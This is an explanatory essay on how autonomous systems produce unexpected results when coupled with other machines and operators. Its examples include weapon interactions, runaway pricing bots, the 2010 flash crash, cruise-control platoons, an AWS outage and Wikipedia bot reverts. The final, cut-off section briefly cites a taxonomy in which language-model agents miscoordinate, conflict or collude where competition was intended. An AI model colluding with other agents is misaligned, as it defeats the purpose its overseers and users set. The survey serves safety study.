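# How autonomous systems interact unpredictably with other machines and with human operators

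## What counts as an interaction, and what do "non-linear" and "stochastic" mean?

Autonomous systems are machines that, once activated, sense their surroundings and select actions without further human commands. Engineers mostly design and assess such a machine by itself, against its intended task. In use, it also receives signals from other machines and works alongside people who react to it, and the combination sometimes behaves in ways nobody expected from knowing the parts. This has happened in markets and aviation, and the problem is most serious with weapons.

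Suppose an air-defence battery uses its own radar and a neighbouring unit's. Both radars track the same friendly aircraft, and the timestamps on their reports are within the permitted error. But when the battery's software combines the two sets of positions into one path, the aircraft appears to move at the speed of a missile. The software applies its rule for fast objects and recommends firing. The operator, who has ten seconds to decide and orders to go by the speed reading, approves.

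In this hypothetical example, every part met its specification, but together they fired at the wrong object. Real air defences under human supervision have shot down aircraft in friendly-fire accidents before an operator could deactivate them, according to *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

### The basic terms

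People disagree about where autonomy begins. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines autonomous systems as those that select actions after some assessment of their environment, while "automated" systems follow rules that allow no deviation. The ICRC finds no clear technical line between the two and uses "autonomous" for both. This wider usage suits the study of interactions, because a thermostat can take part in a runaway exchange as easily as a neural network can.

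An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain artificial intelligence. A 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by ICRC, found 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some part of targeting. Of these, 49 met ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and such weapons generally run on simple rules. "Select" here means that a sensor reading and a program, rather than a person, determine which object the weapon attacks. The word does not imply a mind, and *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) rejects all talk of machines that "decide" or "choose".

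The operator is the person who sets limits on what the machine does, watches it, or can stop it. A cook who sets an oven timer and goes into the next room counts as an operator.

A coupling is a link that makes the output of one system or person an input of another, as when a ringing doorbell brings someone to the door. Couplings can turn a trivial fault into a lethal one. Software that mislabels a photograph in a holiday album does no harm, but if the label goes straight to a weapon that engages anything labelled a threat, the same error can start an attack that nobody foresaw.

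A chain of couplings that returns to its starting point forms a feedback loop, in which the system reacts to the effects of its own actions. For example, two people might share an electric blanket with a control for each side, but with the controls swapped. When one person feels cold and turns up the heat, the other gets warmer and turns the heat down, which makes the first person even colder. Whether the exchange dies out or keeps growing depends on its loop gain, the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks each time it goes round the loop.

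The escalation occurs even though both sleepers act normally and both controls work properly. It is an example of emergent behaviour, which a coupled system shows as a whole but none of its parts shows alone. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) recommends treating autonomous weapons as "systems of systems", made up of sensors, software, controls and many other elements. Hidden interactions among those elements, or between the weapon and other machines, can create feedback loops and other emergent effects with unintended risks.

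A non-linear response is not proportional to its cause. A smoke alarm stays silent as smoke thickens, until a little more sets it off at full volume. Similarly, under the battery's rule for fast objects, a small timing error affects the result only if it pushes the apparent speed over the threshold.

A stochastic process is partly random, so the same conditions can lead to different outcomes, and we can state only how likely each one is. For example, someone who leaves for work at eight every morning arrives at a different time each day. A process can have either property without the other, since the smoke alarm is non-linear but not random, and the commute is random but has no threshold.

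### Three sources of surprise

Something random may happen inside the machine, such as electrical noise in a sensor. Machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from examples, is a harder case. UNIDIR calls machine-learning systems stochastic but says little about why. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) explains that training adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs match a set of known examples as closely as possible. Given a new input, the function then produces the most likely output based on those examples, and that output may be wrong in any particular case.

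Much of the chance lies in which examples were used in training and which images turn up afterwards, rather than in a random process inside the weapon. Stadelmann and colleagues know of no deployed system that goes on learning in use, and they also point out that developers normally fix the function before deploying it. A fixed image classifier will usually give the same answer to the same image every time, whereas chatbots often add a deliberate random draw.

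Small error rates of this kind add up quickly. Stadelmann and colleagues consider an inspection system that classifies 95% of images correctly and must examine 30 images to pass one large item. If mistakes on different images are independent, the chance of at least one mistake per item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. If mistakes cluster on a few difficult items, fewer items are affected, but each of those has more mistakes.

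Randomness also comes from what the machine encounters. An anti-personnel landmine detonates under anything above a certain weight, so its mechanism is not random, but nobody can predict who or what will step on it, or when.

Not knowing how the parts connect is a separate problem that involves no randomness. In the blanket example, looking at the plugs would have explained what was happening. UNIDIR observes that operators often cannot detect a hidden feedback loop directly and have to infer it, which is hard when the loop is not part of how they understand the system. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit what they thought the plant could do.

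The distinction between ignorance and chance matters because repeated trials help only with chance. A thousand trials will give a fair estimate of how often a noisy sensor misreads. But testing the battery without its neighbour's radar will not reveal the timing error, however many trials are run or however carefully the results are analysed.

A deterministic system, meaning one with no randomness, can be unpredictable even to someone who knows every connection in it. A simple example is the logistic map, a feedback loop with a single non-linear rule, although no weapon runs on it. The rule replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), and the result is fed back in. If one run starts at 0.300000 and another at 0.300001, they still agree to within 0.0005 after ten rounds. After twenty rounds, one is at 0.942 and the other at 0.033. The gap roughly doubles each round on average, so measuring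 the starting value a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about ten rounds.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns that something similar can happen in a single pass through a neural network, where small disturbances of the input may produce chaotic changes in the output. The framework contrasts such networks with deterministic software and implies that such software can be tested exhaustively, but this is true only of small programs. Forty on-off inputs allow about 1.1 trillion combinations, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 35 years.

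### Reliability and predictability

Reliability is how often a system performs its specified function under stated conditions. Predictability is how well a person can say in advance what the system will do in a given setting. Suppose a weapon's image classifier labels 99% of its test images correctly, and every test image shows vehicles in a desert by day. Its accuracy over a snow-covered town at dusk might be 98% or 40%, and there is no way to tell which from the test. The errors might also follow a pattern, with every bus that has snow on its roof labelled as the same type of military lorry.

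The classifier will still label each bus, because the fitted function returns an output for any input, even one far from all its training examples. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a study of data problems in military systems, describes the resulting failures as "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". A commander can know that some failures will occur, but not which ones.

The ICRC further distinguishes two senses of predictability. In the narrow sense, it means knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, and in the broad sense, knowing the outcome of using it. The landmine is reliable and highly predictable in the narrow sense, but its consequences are hard to predict. The same is true of a loitering weapon (a cross between a missile and a drone) that circles until it detects a certain type of radar signal and then dives on the source. Its user knows exactly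 what triggers it but not which radar it will hit, where, or whether civilians will be nearby. An old car that never starts in frost, by contrast, is thoroughly predictable but not at all reliable.

A system can also be predictable but wrong, like a clock that always runs five minutes fast. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, tie predictability to the question of what an AI system will do, whether or not the outcome is correct.

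Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, pairs predictability with understandability, meaning that a system should do what people expect, for reasons they can follow. This pairing matches ICRC's division fairly well, since understanding concerns the process and expectation mostly concerns the result. Spazian and colleagues, who draw on Holland Michel's study, add that neither quality is static or universally measurable, because both vary with the environment and with the user's capacity to understand the system. An experienced crew may find a system predictable that baffles its replacements. A single predictability score for a weapon would therefore leave out the effects of user and environment.

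### Who can stop the machine, and when

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) distinguishes three relationships between an operator and an autonomous function, based on when the operator can intervene.

In semi-autonomous operation, or "human in the loop", the machine performs a task and then waits for a person's approval to continue, as when a phone waits for its user's permission to install an update. Similarly, the sentry guns that some countries place on their borders identify and select human targets by themselves but need a person's authorization to fire.

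In supervised operation, or "human on the loop", the machine keeps running unless the operator stops it, as when a driver uses cruise control with a foot near the brake. According to the ICRC, humans supervise almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time.

In fully autonomous operation, or "human out of the loop", the operator cannot observe and correct the machine in time. Scharre gives the example of a thermostat in an empty house, where the owner finds out whether it worked properly only after coming home. A buried landmine is a military example.

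The arrangement matters because it sets the time between the start of a failure and its correction. Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do in that interval, which depends on how long the interval lasts and how hazardous the task is. If a gun can engage a new target every two seconds, and its supervisor needs ten seconds to notice a fault and stop it, the gun can make about five wrong engagements in that time. Making the gun wait for approval removes that risk, but in the air-defence example the operator approved the shot because the screen showed the same false speed that had triggered the software's rule.

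A veto's value also depends on whether the operator can use it. The ICRC requires that the operator know the current situation, have enough time, and have a working means of intervening, but people often lack one of these.

### How the concern reached the weapons debate

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Their early talks focused mainly on law and ethics, especially who would be responsible for a machine's unlawful attack. In April 2016, the ethicist Wendell Wallach raised a different concern with them, arguing in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (Wallach, 2016) that engineers' traditional standards of reliability were no longer sufficient for machines with growing autonomy and a capacity to learn.

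Wallach argued that autonomous systems are complex adaptive systems, which occasionally act unpredictably and have tipping points. He attributed their failures to human error, design flaws, misjudged odds, rare events that nobody had thought of, and what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents", disasters in which no one does anything wrong. Only exhaustive testing could show whether such a system will misbehave, he argued, and nobody can afford it, because every software fix or new feature can alter behaviour and so requires more testing. He treated risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences, so it rises with the power of the munition. He concluded that states should prohibit autonomous systems able to launch nuclear weapons, and he favoured a broad prohibition with perhaps a few exceptions.

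The weak step in his argument is the one from "autonomous" to "complex adaptive". A landmine is autonomous but not adaptive, and most existing autonomous weapons follow simple rules. His sharpest warning is about weapons that rewrite their own programming on the battlefield, but ten years later Stadelmann and colleagues could not find any such weapons in deployment. "Complex adaptive" is a much better description of the weapon, crew, neighbouring units and enemy taken together, because together they adapt even when the weapon's software stays fixed.

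UNIDIR's 2016 paper takes that wider view. It grew out of an expert meeting held in the same month as Wallach's statement, with both Wallach and Scharre among the participants, and it includes a chart of possible causes of failure with the weapon at the centre. The chart lists coding errors, poor design and insufficient testing, but many of the other causes lie outside the machine: poor training, badly designed interfaces, automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for evidence against it), civilian objects that resemble targets, surroundings that change after launch, and an adversary's jamming or deception. It also lists "hidden interactions" and "flash war", an inadvertent clash between opposing machines. The chart records what the experts thought possible but gives no frequencies, so testers can't use it to decide whether to spend more time on coding errors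 or hidden interactions.

By 2020, the chair's summary of the Geneva talks listed reliability and predictability among the characteristics of autonomous weapons under discussion. The terms still had no settled meaning. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), the press release for Holland Michel's study that September, reported "significant ambiguity" over what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable.

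## How can machines that are predictable alone become unpredictable together?

A program that prices a book at a fixed multiple of a rival's price is easy to predict, since anyone who knows the rival's price can calculate the result. But in April 2011, two such programs on Amazon drove the price of an out-of-print textbook on fruit flies to $23,698,655.93.

### Loop gain

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), the biologist Michael Eisen describes how he watched the prices climb and worked out both rules. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the seller bordeebook, just undercutting it. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and charged enough to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one. Both rules make commercial sense, and either would produce a stable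 price against a rival whose price was fixed.

Together they formed a feedback loop that multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, each day, so the prices doubled roughly every three days. Eisen's figures fit this well. Early in his observations bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds at the same rate give a price within $50 of the 18 April peak. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. If the climb had begun at that level, it would have taken about 51 days, which suggests that nobody at either firm looked at the price for seven weeks. Loops between trading programs, such as those active in the US stock-market crash of May 2010, can repeat many times a second.

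In the UNIDIR study *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), Vignard uses the bookseller case to warn about military systems. She points out that each algorithm in such incidents follows its own "correct" logic, and she calls the effects of their interaction unpredictable by definition. That goes too far for this case, because Eisen could predict the next price to five significant digits once he knew both pricing rules. The loop was unstable, but it surprised the sellers only because neither had looked at both rules.

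When the loop gain is below one, errors shrink instead of growing. If bordeebook had charged $60 plus half of profnath's price, the gain would have been just under 0.5, and bordeebook's price would have settled near $120. If a typing error had then added $100 to profnath's price, the excess would have shrunk to about $50 after one round, $25 after two and $12.50 after three.

Engineers have measured both kinds of gain in lines of cars with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. The cars form a chain rather than a loop, but the arithmetic is the same because each car multiplies the disturbance that reaches it. *Adaptive Estimation-Based Safety-Critical Cruise Control of Vehicular Platoons* (2023) reports a test in which the lead vehicle's speed varied by 0.2 metres per second, and the speeds of the three automated vehicles behind it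 varied by 0.107, 0.061 and 0.037. The average gain was 0.57 per car, so the disturbance shrank as it passed down the line.

Commercial systems did worse. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 models sold in the United States and concluded that all seven amplify disturbances. They then lined up seven identical cars behind a lead vehicle, which slowed from 50 to 44 miles per hour. Each car braked harder than the one in front, and the last slowed by 25 miles per hour, so the drop in speed grew by about 23 percent per car.

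When each car slightly amplifies variations in speed, the increase can be too small to notice between two cars but still matter in a long line. In a simulation in *NOVA* (2026), each car amplified a slow variation in speed by 0.65%, which compounds to 14% over 20 cars. Over 200 cars, the same rate would multiply the variation by 3.7.

A cruise-control system's gain, the factor by which it amplifies or damps a disturbance, depends on how quickly the disturbance rises and falls. A single braking event mixes slow and fast variations, and some may grow along the line while others fade. This probably explains a result in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019), where a luxury electric car's system damped a slowdown in platoons of moderate size but amplified it in longer ones. The gap between cars also matters. *Understanding Collective Stability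 of ACC Systems* (2025), a review of such tests, reports that short time gaps led to instability and longer ones promoted stability, although Gunter and colleagues found the seven car models they tested unstable even at the longest setting.

Adding a machine can also stabilise an unstable system. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, put 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres round, so the effects of each driver's braking eventually came back to that driver. When people drove every car, stop-and-go waves appeared in every run, although nothing blocked the road. They then switched one car to a controller that kept it near the traffic's average speed and let the gap in front vary. The waves died away, fuel use fell by up to 40%, and up to 15% more cars passed a given point. A trained human driver who followed the same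 strategy also damped the waves, so the benefit came from the strategy rather than from automation. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, later reduced speed oscillations on a motorway near Nashville with a single car in one of four lanes.

### Thresholds

When the last car in the seven-car test slowed below 25 miles per hour, the minimum speed for its cruise control, the system handed control back to the driver. Gunter and colleagues had also simulated the line, using a model fitted to tests of two cars at a time. The model predicted that the last car would slow by 21 miles per hour, rather than the actual 25, which would have kept it above the cut-off with the cruise control still on.

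Thresholds can also make two machines keep each other in a state that neither would stay in alone. Suppose two warning radars stand on neighbouring hills, and each transmits only while it receives at least 100 units of radio energy. The background supplies 60 units, and a transmission from the other hill adds 50. If a passing lorry's radio adds 39 units at one radar, nothing happens, but if it adds 40, that radar starts to transmit. The other radar then receives 110 units and starts too, so the first would receive 110 even without the lorry. Both keep transmitting after the lorry has gone, and an engineer who arrives later will find no sign of what started them.

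Adding up to 39 extra units has no effect, but one more starts a permanent exchange between the two machines. An engineer who tested the pair with small disturbances would therefore have measured a loop gain of zero.

The pair of radars is harder to test than one alone, because each radar's input depends on whether the other is transmitting. A tester can map a single radar's behaviour by raising the input slowly from zero. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a study for the US Department of Defense, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) hold that machines based on simple thresholds pose no new difficulty for testers, which is reasonable for one radar but not for the pair.

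Designers can move a threshold but can't eliminate the problem of borderline cases. Sparrow and colleagues describe a Doppler radar, which picks out targets by their motion. Raising its detection threshold reduces false alarms from wind but makes the radar miss more slow-moving targets, so someone has to choose which error is worse.

### Sensitivity to starting conditions

The signal in a loop with a gain above one can't grow forever if something in the loop limits it. It may settle at the limit, or it may keep moving in a way that is very hard to forecast.

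Two simple machines are enough to show how. A doubler multiplies any number it receives by two. A reflector passes on numbers up to 1 unchanged and subtracts larger ones from 2, so that 1.2 becomes 0.8. Each is predictable by itself. If the two are connected in a loop and the doubler is given 0.3, the number after each pass through both machines is 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.4, and from there it alternates between 0.8 and 0.4 indefinitely.

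A new run that starts at 0.300001 instead looks the same for a while. After ten rounds it is at 0.799, compared with 0.8 in the original run. After twenty rounds it is at 0.151, while the original is again at 0.8. The doubler doubles every difference between the two runs, and the reflector keeps both runs between 0 and 1 without removing the difference. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes chaotic systems in general as combining stretching with contraction, so that nearby paths separate exponentially but stay within bounds.

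The logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), behaves the same way. If x = sin²θ, the next value is 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ). Each round therefore doubles the angle θ, along with any error in it. Twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million, which is why the map's two runs drifted apart within twenty rounds.

Measured in x itself, errors grow unevenly. A small error grows 3.6 times in one round at x = 0.95 and almost vanishes at x = 0.5, but on average it doubles. The natural logarithm of this average growth factor is the Lyapunov exponent, which is about 0.69 per round here. A positive exponent is the usual sign of chaos. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions that the exponent describes infinitely small errors over an infinite time. A real error may grow much faster for a while, so a forecaster who relies on the exponent alone may overestimate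 how long a forecast will stay reliable.

The best-known natural example is the weather. In 1963, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found the same sensitivity in a model of moving air with only three variables. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites his result as the reason weather can be forecast only a limited time ahead, however accurate the initial data.

Machines that learn from each other can become chaotic even without a built-in source of chaos. Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors and gradually shifts towards the moves that have worked well. Against an opponent who favours rock, it drifts towards paper and stays there. Against a second learning program, each shift changes what the other one learns. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* models this pair and finds periodic behaviour in some cases and chaos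 in others, with no randomness in the equations.

Rock-paper-scissors might be a special case, so Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games at random and let two learners play them. Under some conditions the players' strategies settled down. Under others they cycled or became chaotic, and the chaos could involve so many variables that the strategies were "effectively random". Both sides in these mathematical models learn continuously, so the results don't carry over directly to weapons whose software stays fixed in use, though the crews and commanders on both sides keep learning.

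### Chance and cascades

So far every machine has responded in the same way to the same input. In practice, a signal from one machine often sets off another only some of the time. Suppose a large network of sensors shares its alerts, and each false alarm sets off R further false alarms on average. One initial alarm leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below one, and there are so many sensors that alarms rarely reach the same one twice, the expected total is

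1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

The total, including the initial alarm, is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 100 when R is 0.99. R acts as a loop gain for chance events, and the closer it is to one, the more generations of alarms pass before the cascade dies out.

A small change in the coupling can produce the last of these jumps. If each sensor has 20 neighbours and a false alarm has a 4.5% chance of setting off each of them, R is 0.9. If that chance rises to 4.95%, perhaps because a software update makes the sensors slightly more responsive, R rises to 0.99 and the expected cascade becomes ten times as large.

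The number of alarms also varies widely around the average. If the sensors respond independently of one another, more than a third of initial alarms at R = 0.99 set off no others, while between 1% and 2% lead to more than a thousand alarms. An operator could therefore see dozens of isolated false alarms and conclude that they do not spread, before one sets off a thousand others.

The formula no longer applies when R is above one. At R = 1.1, most cascades still die out by chance, but about 18% keep spreading until they run out of sensors that haven't yet raised an alarm. A small network runs out sooner, so a cascade among 50 sensors can't reach the 100 alarms that the formula gives for R = 0.99.

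### Hidden couplings

All of these calculations need a list of which machines affect which, and the list is often incomplete. A major internet outage in October 2025 began when programs designed to be independent affected each other. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the automatic maintenance of address records for DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other cloud services depend on.

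AWS ran three copies of the program that updates these records, independently and in separate locations for resilience, but all three wrote to the same records. On the night of 19 October, one copy was running unusually late. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached the database's main record, another copy had installed a much newer plan. The late copy overwrote that plan with its old one. The other copy then ran its routine clean-up, which deletes plans that are many versions out of date, and so deleted the plan now in force. The database no longer had an address, and none of the three copies could repair the record.

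Engineers restored the address within about two and a half hours, but the recovery then stalled. A management program had lost its connections to many physical servers and tried to re-establish them. There were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, and retries added to the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". In the terms of the alarm network, each failure was producing at least one more. The collapse ended only after engineers held back incoming work and restarted the machines running the program.

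The outage also exposed a weakness unrelated to retries. A defect made Redshift, a data-storage service, depend on an identity check in Virginia, so some customers around the world could not log in.

Machines with no data link can still affect each other through their surroundings. For example, if radios on the same frequencies each raise their power to be heard above the others, each adds to the noise that makes the others raise theirs. This creates a feedback loop that would not appear on a wiring diagram. Two vehicles that navigate by the same satellite signal will drift off course together if the signal is wrong.

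Shared software and training data can make machines fail together even when they are far apart and never exchange a signal. Sparrow and colleagues warn that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, and that these "coherent failures" may affect a whole force at the same time. Suppose 100 sensors each raise a false alarm on one day in ten. If their errors are independent, there will be about ten false alarms a day, and seldom fewer than four or more than sixteen. If all 100 run the same software on the same data feed, they will all raise a false alarm on one day in ten and none will on the other days. Both cases average ten false alarms a day, and testing a single sensor would give the same error rate in both.

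Identical machines also make poor checks on one another. If a classifier mislabels a certain type of bus as a military lorry, nine more copies will make the same mistake. Buying from different suppliers reduces this danger but brings back the earlier one, because different systems can interact in ways nobody has tested. Vignard describes the choice as a balance between diversity, which limits shared flaws, and uniformity, which makes systems easier to integrate. She doesn't say where the balance lies, and it probably depends on whether the machines mostly work in parallel or mostly use one another's outputs.

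### What remains predictable

Yasseri (2017) argues in *Never mind killer robots* that unpredictability increases exponentially as more machines join a system. The number of possible states does grow exponentially, since 100 machines that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. But people seldom need to know the exact combination. With 100 independent sensors, nobody can say which ones will raise false alarms tomorrow, but the total can be forecast with a smaller percentage error than with five sensors. Coupling between the sensors, rather than their number, makes the total hard to forecast.

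Even a chaotic system has regular features. Nobody can forecast the fiftieth value of the logistic map from a starting value known to six decimal places. But the value will lie between 0 and 1, and in a long run from almost any starting point, about 41% of the values fall in the top or bottom tenth of that range. Similarly, forecasters can't name the rainy days of next April but can say roughly how many there will be.

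In *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense*, written for the Lieber Institute, the researcher Daniel Trusilo applies this idea to drone swarms. He argues that single drones may become less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable at its task, though he supports this with reasoning rather than measurements. The swarm's reliability helps only where the overall result is what matters. A commander may care only whether the swarm finds its target, but people on the ground also need to know where each armed drone will go.

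A known distribution also holds only while the couplings that produced it stay the same. Records from an alarm network at R = 0.9 would badly mislead its operators after an update had raised R to 0.99. Limits that don't depend on the interaction are more reliable. A ceiling of $200 in either seller's program would have stopped the fly book's price from rising within days, whatever the rival program did, and a gun with 50 rounds in its magazine can fire at most 50.

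## What has been observed when automated systems interact with one another?

Like the booksellers' programs, a program selling futures contracts in a US market on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 had no price limit. Within minutes it was part of a crash that regulators later reconstructed almost second by second.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices were already falling on news of the debt crisis in Greece. The main indices were more than 4% below the previous day's close when they dropped another 5–6% within minutes, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. The indices recovered almost as quickly.

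The trouble began with the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual-fund company, which Mother Jones (2010) identifies as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts. The sale, worth about $4.1 billion, was a hedge against a fall in the shares the company owned. According to the regulators' account, reprinted by Financial Planning, such a seller can also hire an intermediary or enter orders by hand. This program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

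The rule makes sense on an ordinary day, when heavy trading usually means many people want to buy. On 6 May, much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold contracts for long. They bought some of the contracts at first but soon began selling too. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report on the most intense phase, when these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators called this "hot potato" trading because the programs rapidly passed the same contracts back and forth.

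The fund's rule, which set sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, did not distinguish these trades from real demand. The 27,000 contracts alone allowed the fund to sell about 2,400 more over the next minute, although the fast traders had bought only about 200 on net. Leaving other trading aside, a seller using this rule speeds up whenever each contract it sells changes hands at least twelve times within a minute. Since 9% of twelve is slightly more than one, each contract sold then leads to the sale of more than one in the next minute.

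Arbitrage traders also spread the fall from futures to shares. They look for two nearly identical things with different prices, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. As the E-mini fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44, they bought futures and sold shares, and a large fund that tracks the same index also fell 3%.

The futures market reached its low at 2:45:28. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange's owner, CME Group, said that sales of 1,100 contracts had pushed the price down 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. During such a pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through (IFM, 2011). The safeguard is meant to prevent a chain reaction of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price falls to a set level and can push it low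 enough to trigger more of them.

Presentation slides from SEC and CFTC (2010) date the start of the rebound to this five-second pause. The timing suggests that the pause caused the rebound, but events from a single afternoon can't prove it. The pause was too short to slow the fund's program much, because the program calculated its pace from a minute of trading. It more likely helped by giving buyers time to enter orders.

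People disagreed about what to blame. Themis Trading, a brokerage, blamed the hot-potato volume rather than the fund's order, because that volume let the program finish in 20 minutes. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, saw "no one culprit" and pointed to a nervous market in which sellers were already struggling to find buyers.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) concluded in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else, which left slower traders with worse prices. For a later version of the paper, they compared transaction records from 6 May with those from the previous three days and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell.

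The fast programs behaved during the crash much as they had on three days without one, so testing them under normal conditions would have found nothing wrong. The argument over blame matters less than it seems, because a minimum sale price in the fund's program could have stopped the loop by itself.

### Wikipedia's editing bots

Machines can also undo each other's work when nothing has gone wrong. Wikipedia's bots are programs that do routine jobs such as repairing links and removing vandalism. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) tracked 1,549 bots in 13 language editions over roughly the encyclopedia's first ten years. They measured disagreement by counting reverts, which are edits that undo someone else's contribution by restoring an earlier version of an article.

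"Even Good Bots Fight: The Case of Wikipedia" tracked how often bots undid each other's edits from 2001 to 2010. The average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times in that period, while the average human reverted other humans 3 times. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's edits for years. The study concluded that bots interact "as unpredictably and as inefficiently as the humans".

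The gap between 105 reverts per bot and 3 per person comes mostly from bots making far more edits, and Tsvetkova and colleagues warn that the higher count does not mean bots fight more. In their data, reverts of other bots made up about 0.2% of edits by bots on English Wikipedia, while reverts of other people made up 7.9% of human edits.

In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) collected 924,945 cases in which one bot reverted another, from seven language editions between 2001 and 2016. They sorted the reverts by the short summaries that bots leave with each edit, and checked samples against the changes made. On encyclopedia articles, 95.8% of the reverts were routine link maintenance. They estimated genuine conflict at about 0.5%, and no more than 4%.

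One of the supposed fights concerned the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In February 2009, an editor added spaces around the dash in its title, and a program named Xqbot updated an old address to point to the new title. Months later, another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot, which ran the same code, pointed the old address back to its previous destination. This appears in the database as DarknessBot undoing Xqbot's work, but both bots were updating the address to match title changes made by people who disagreed about the spacing.

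In the largest apparent attack, Addbot removed 146,614 contributions by other bots from English Wikipedia over 20 days in March 2013. These were links between language editions that a new central database had made redundant, and Wikipedia's editors had approved the removal in advance.

The two studies also measthe frequency of mutual reverts differently, so their results seem to conflict. Tsvetkova and colleagues counted reverts across the whole encyclopedia. Among pairs of English bots with at least one revert between them, 46% had reverts in both directions, against 9% of human pairs. Geiger and Halfaker looked at one article at a time and found that 93.9% of bot reverts drew no revert in return. Two bots that tidy links on thousands of articles will probably each revert the other somewhere, even if they never do so on the same article.

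Geiger and Halfaker's percentages don't apply exactly to the original study, because their data include the mass removal of links in 2013. About 41% of all bot reverts in English Wikipedia articles happened that year. Still, Tsvetkova and colleagues had also traced most of the disagreement to bots that maintain links between languages, and believed it had ended once the central database took over that work.

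Few of the fights between bots were genuine. In one, in July 2016, a bug made Cyberbot II delete parts of references that it should have repaired, while labeling its edits as "rescuing" sources. AnomieBOT, whose job was to fix broken references, put them back, and Cyberbot II deleted them again. The two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times on one page in four days.

RussBot and Cydebot made conflicting edits even though neither had a bug. Editors had decided to rename a category of video games, and an administrator gave Cydebot the new name but forgot to update the page that held RussBot's instructions. Cydebot moved the articles to the new category, RussBot moved them back, and Cydebot moved them again. RussBot's developer soon noticed and corrected the page. Another pair, Mathbot and FrescoBot, formatted links differently and reversed each other's changes for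 more than two years before anyone noticed, probably because FrescoBot ran only every month or two and the links looked the same to readers either way.

An investigator reading the logs of military machines will face the same problem of interpretation. Two drones that repeatedly displace each other from one position may be stuck in a harmful loop or taking turns to recharge. The record of their movements could look identical in both cases, and the machines' own descriptions of their actions could be as wrong as Cyberbot II's. The investigator needs to know each machine's instructions and whether anyone planned the exchange.

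### Teams of language-model agents

Trading programs and Wikipedia bots follow narrow rules. Developers now also build teams of agents from large language models, which generate text and can use software tools. These agents pass each other instructions and results in ordinary language, so almost anything one agent writes can affect what another does.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the possible failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to work together (miscoordination), and agents with different goals may harm each other (conflict). In settings such as markets, where people want agents to compete, they may cooperate instead (collusion). The report adds seven factors that make failure more likely:

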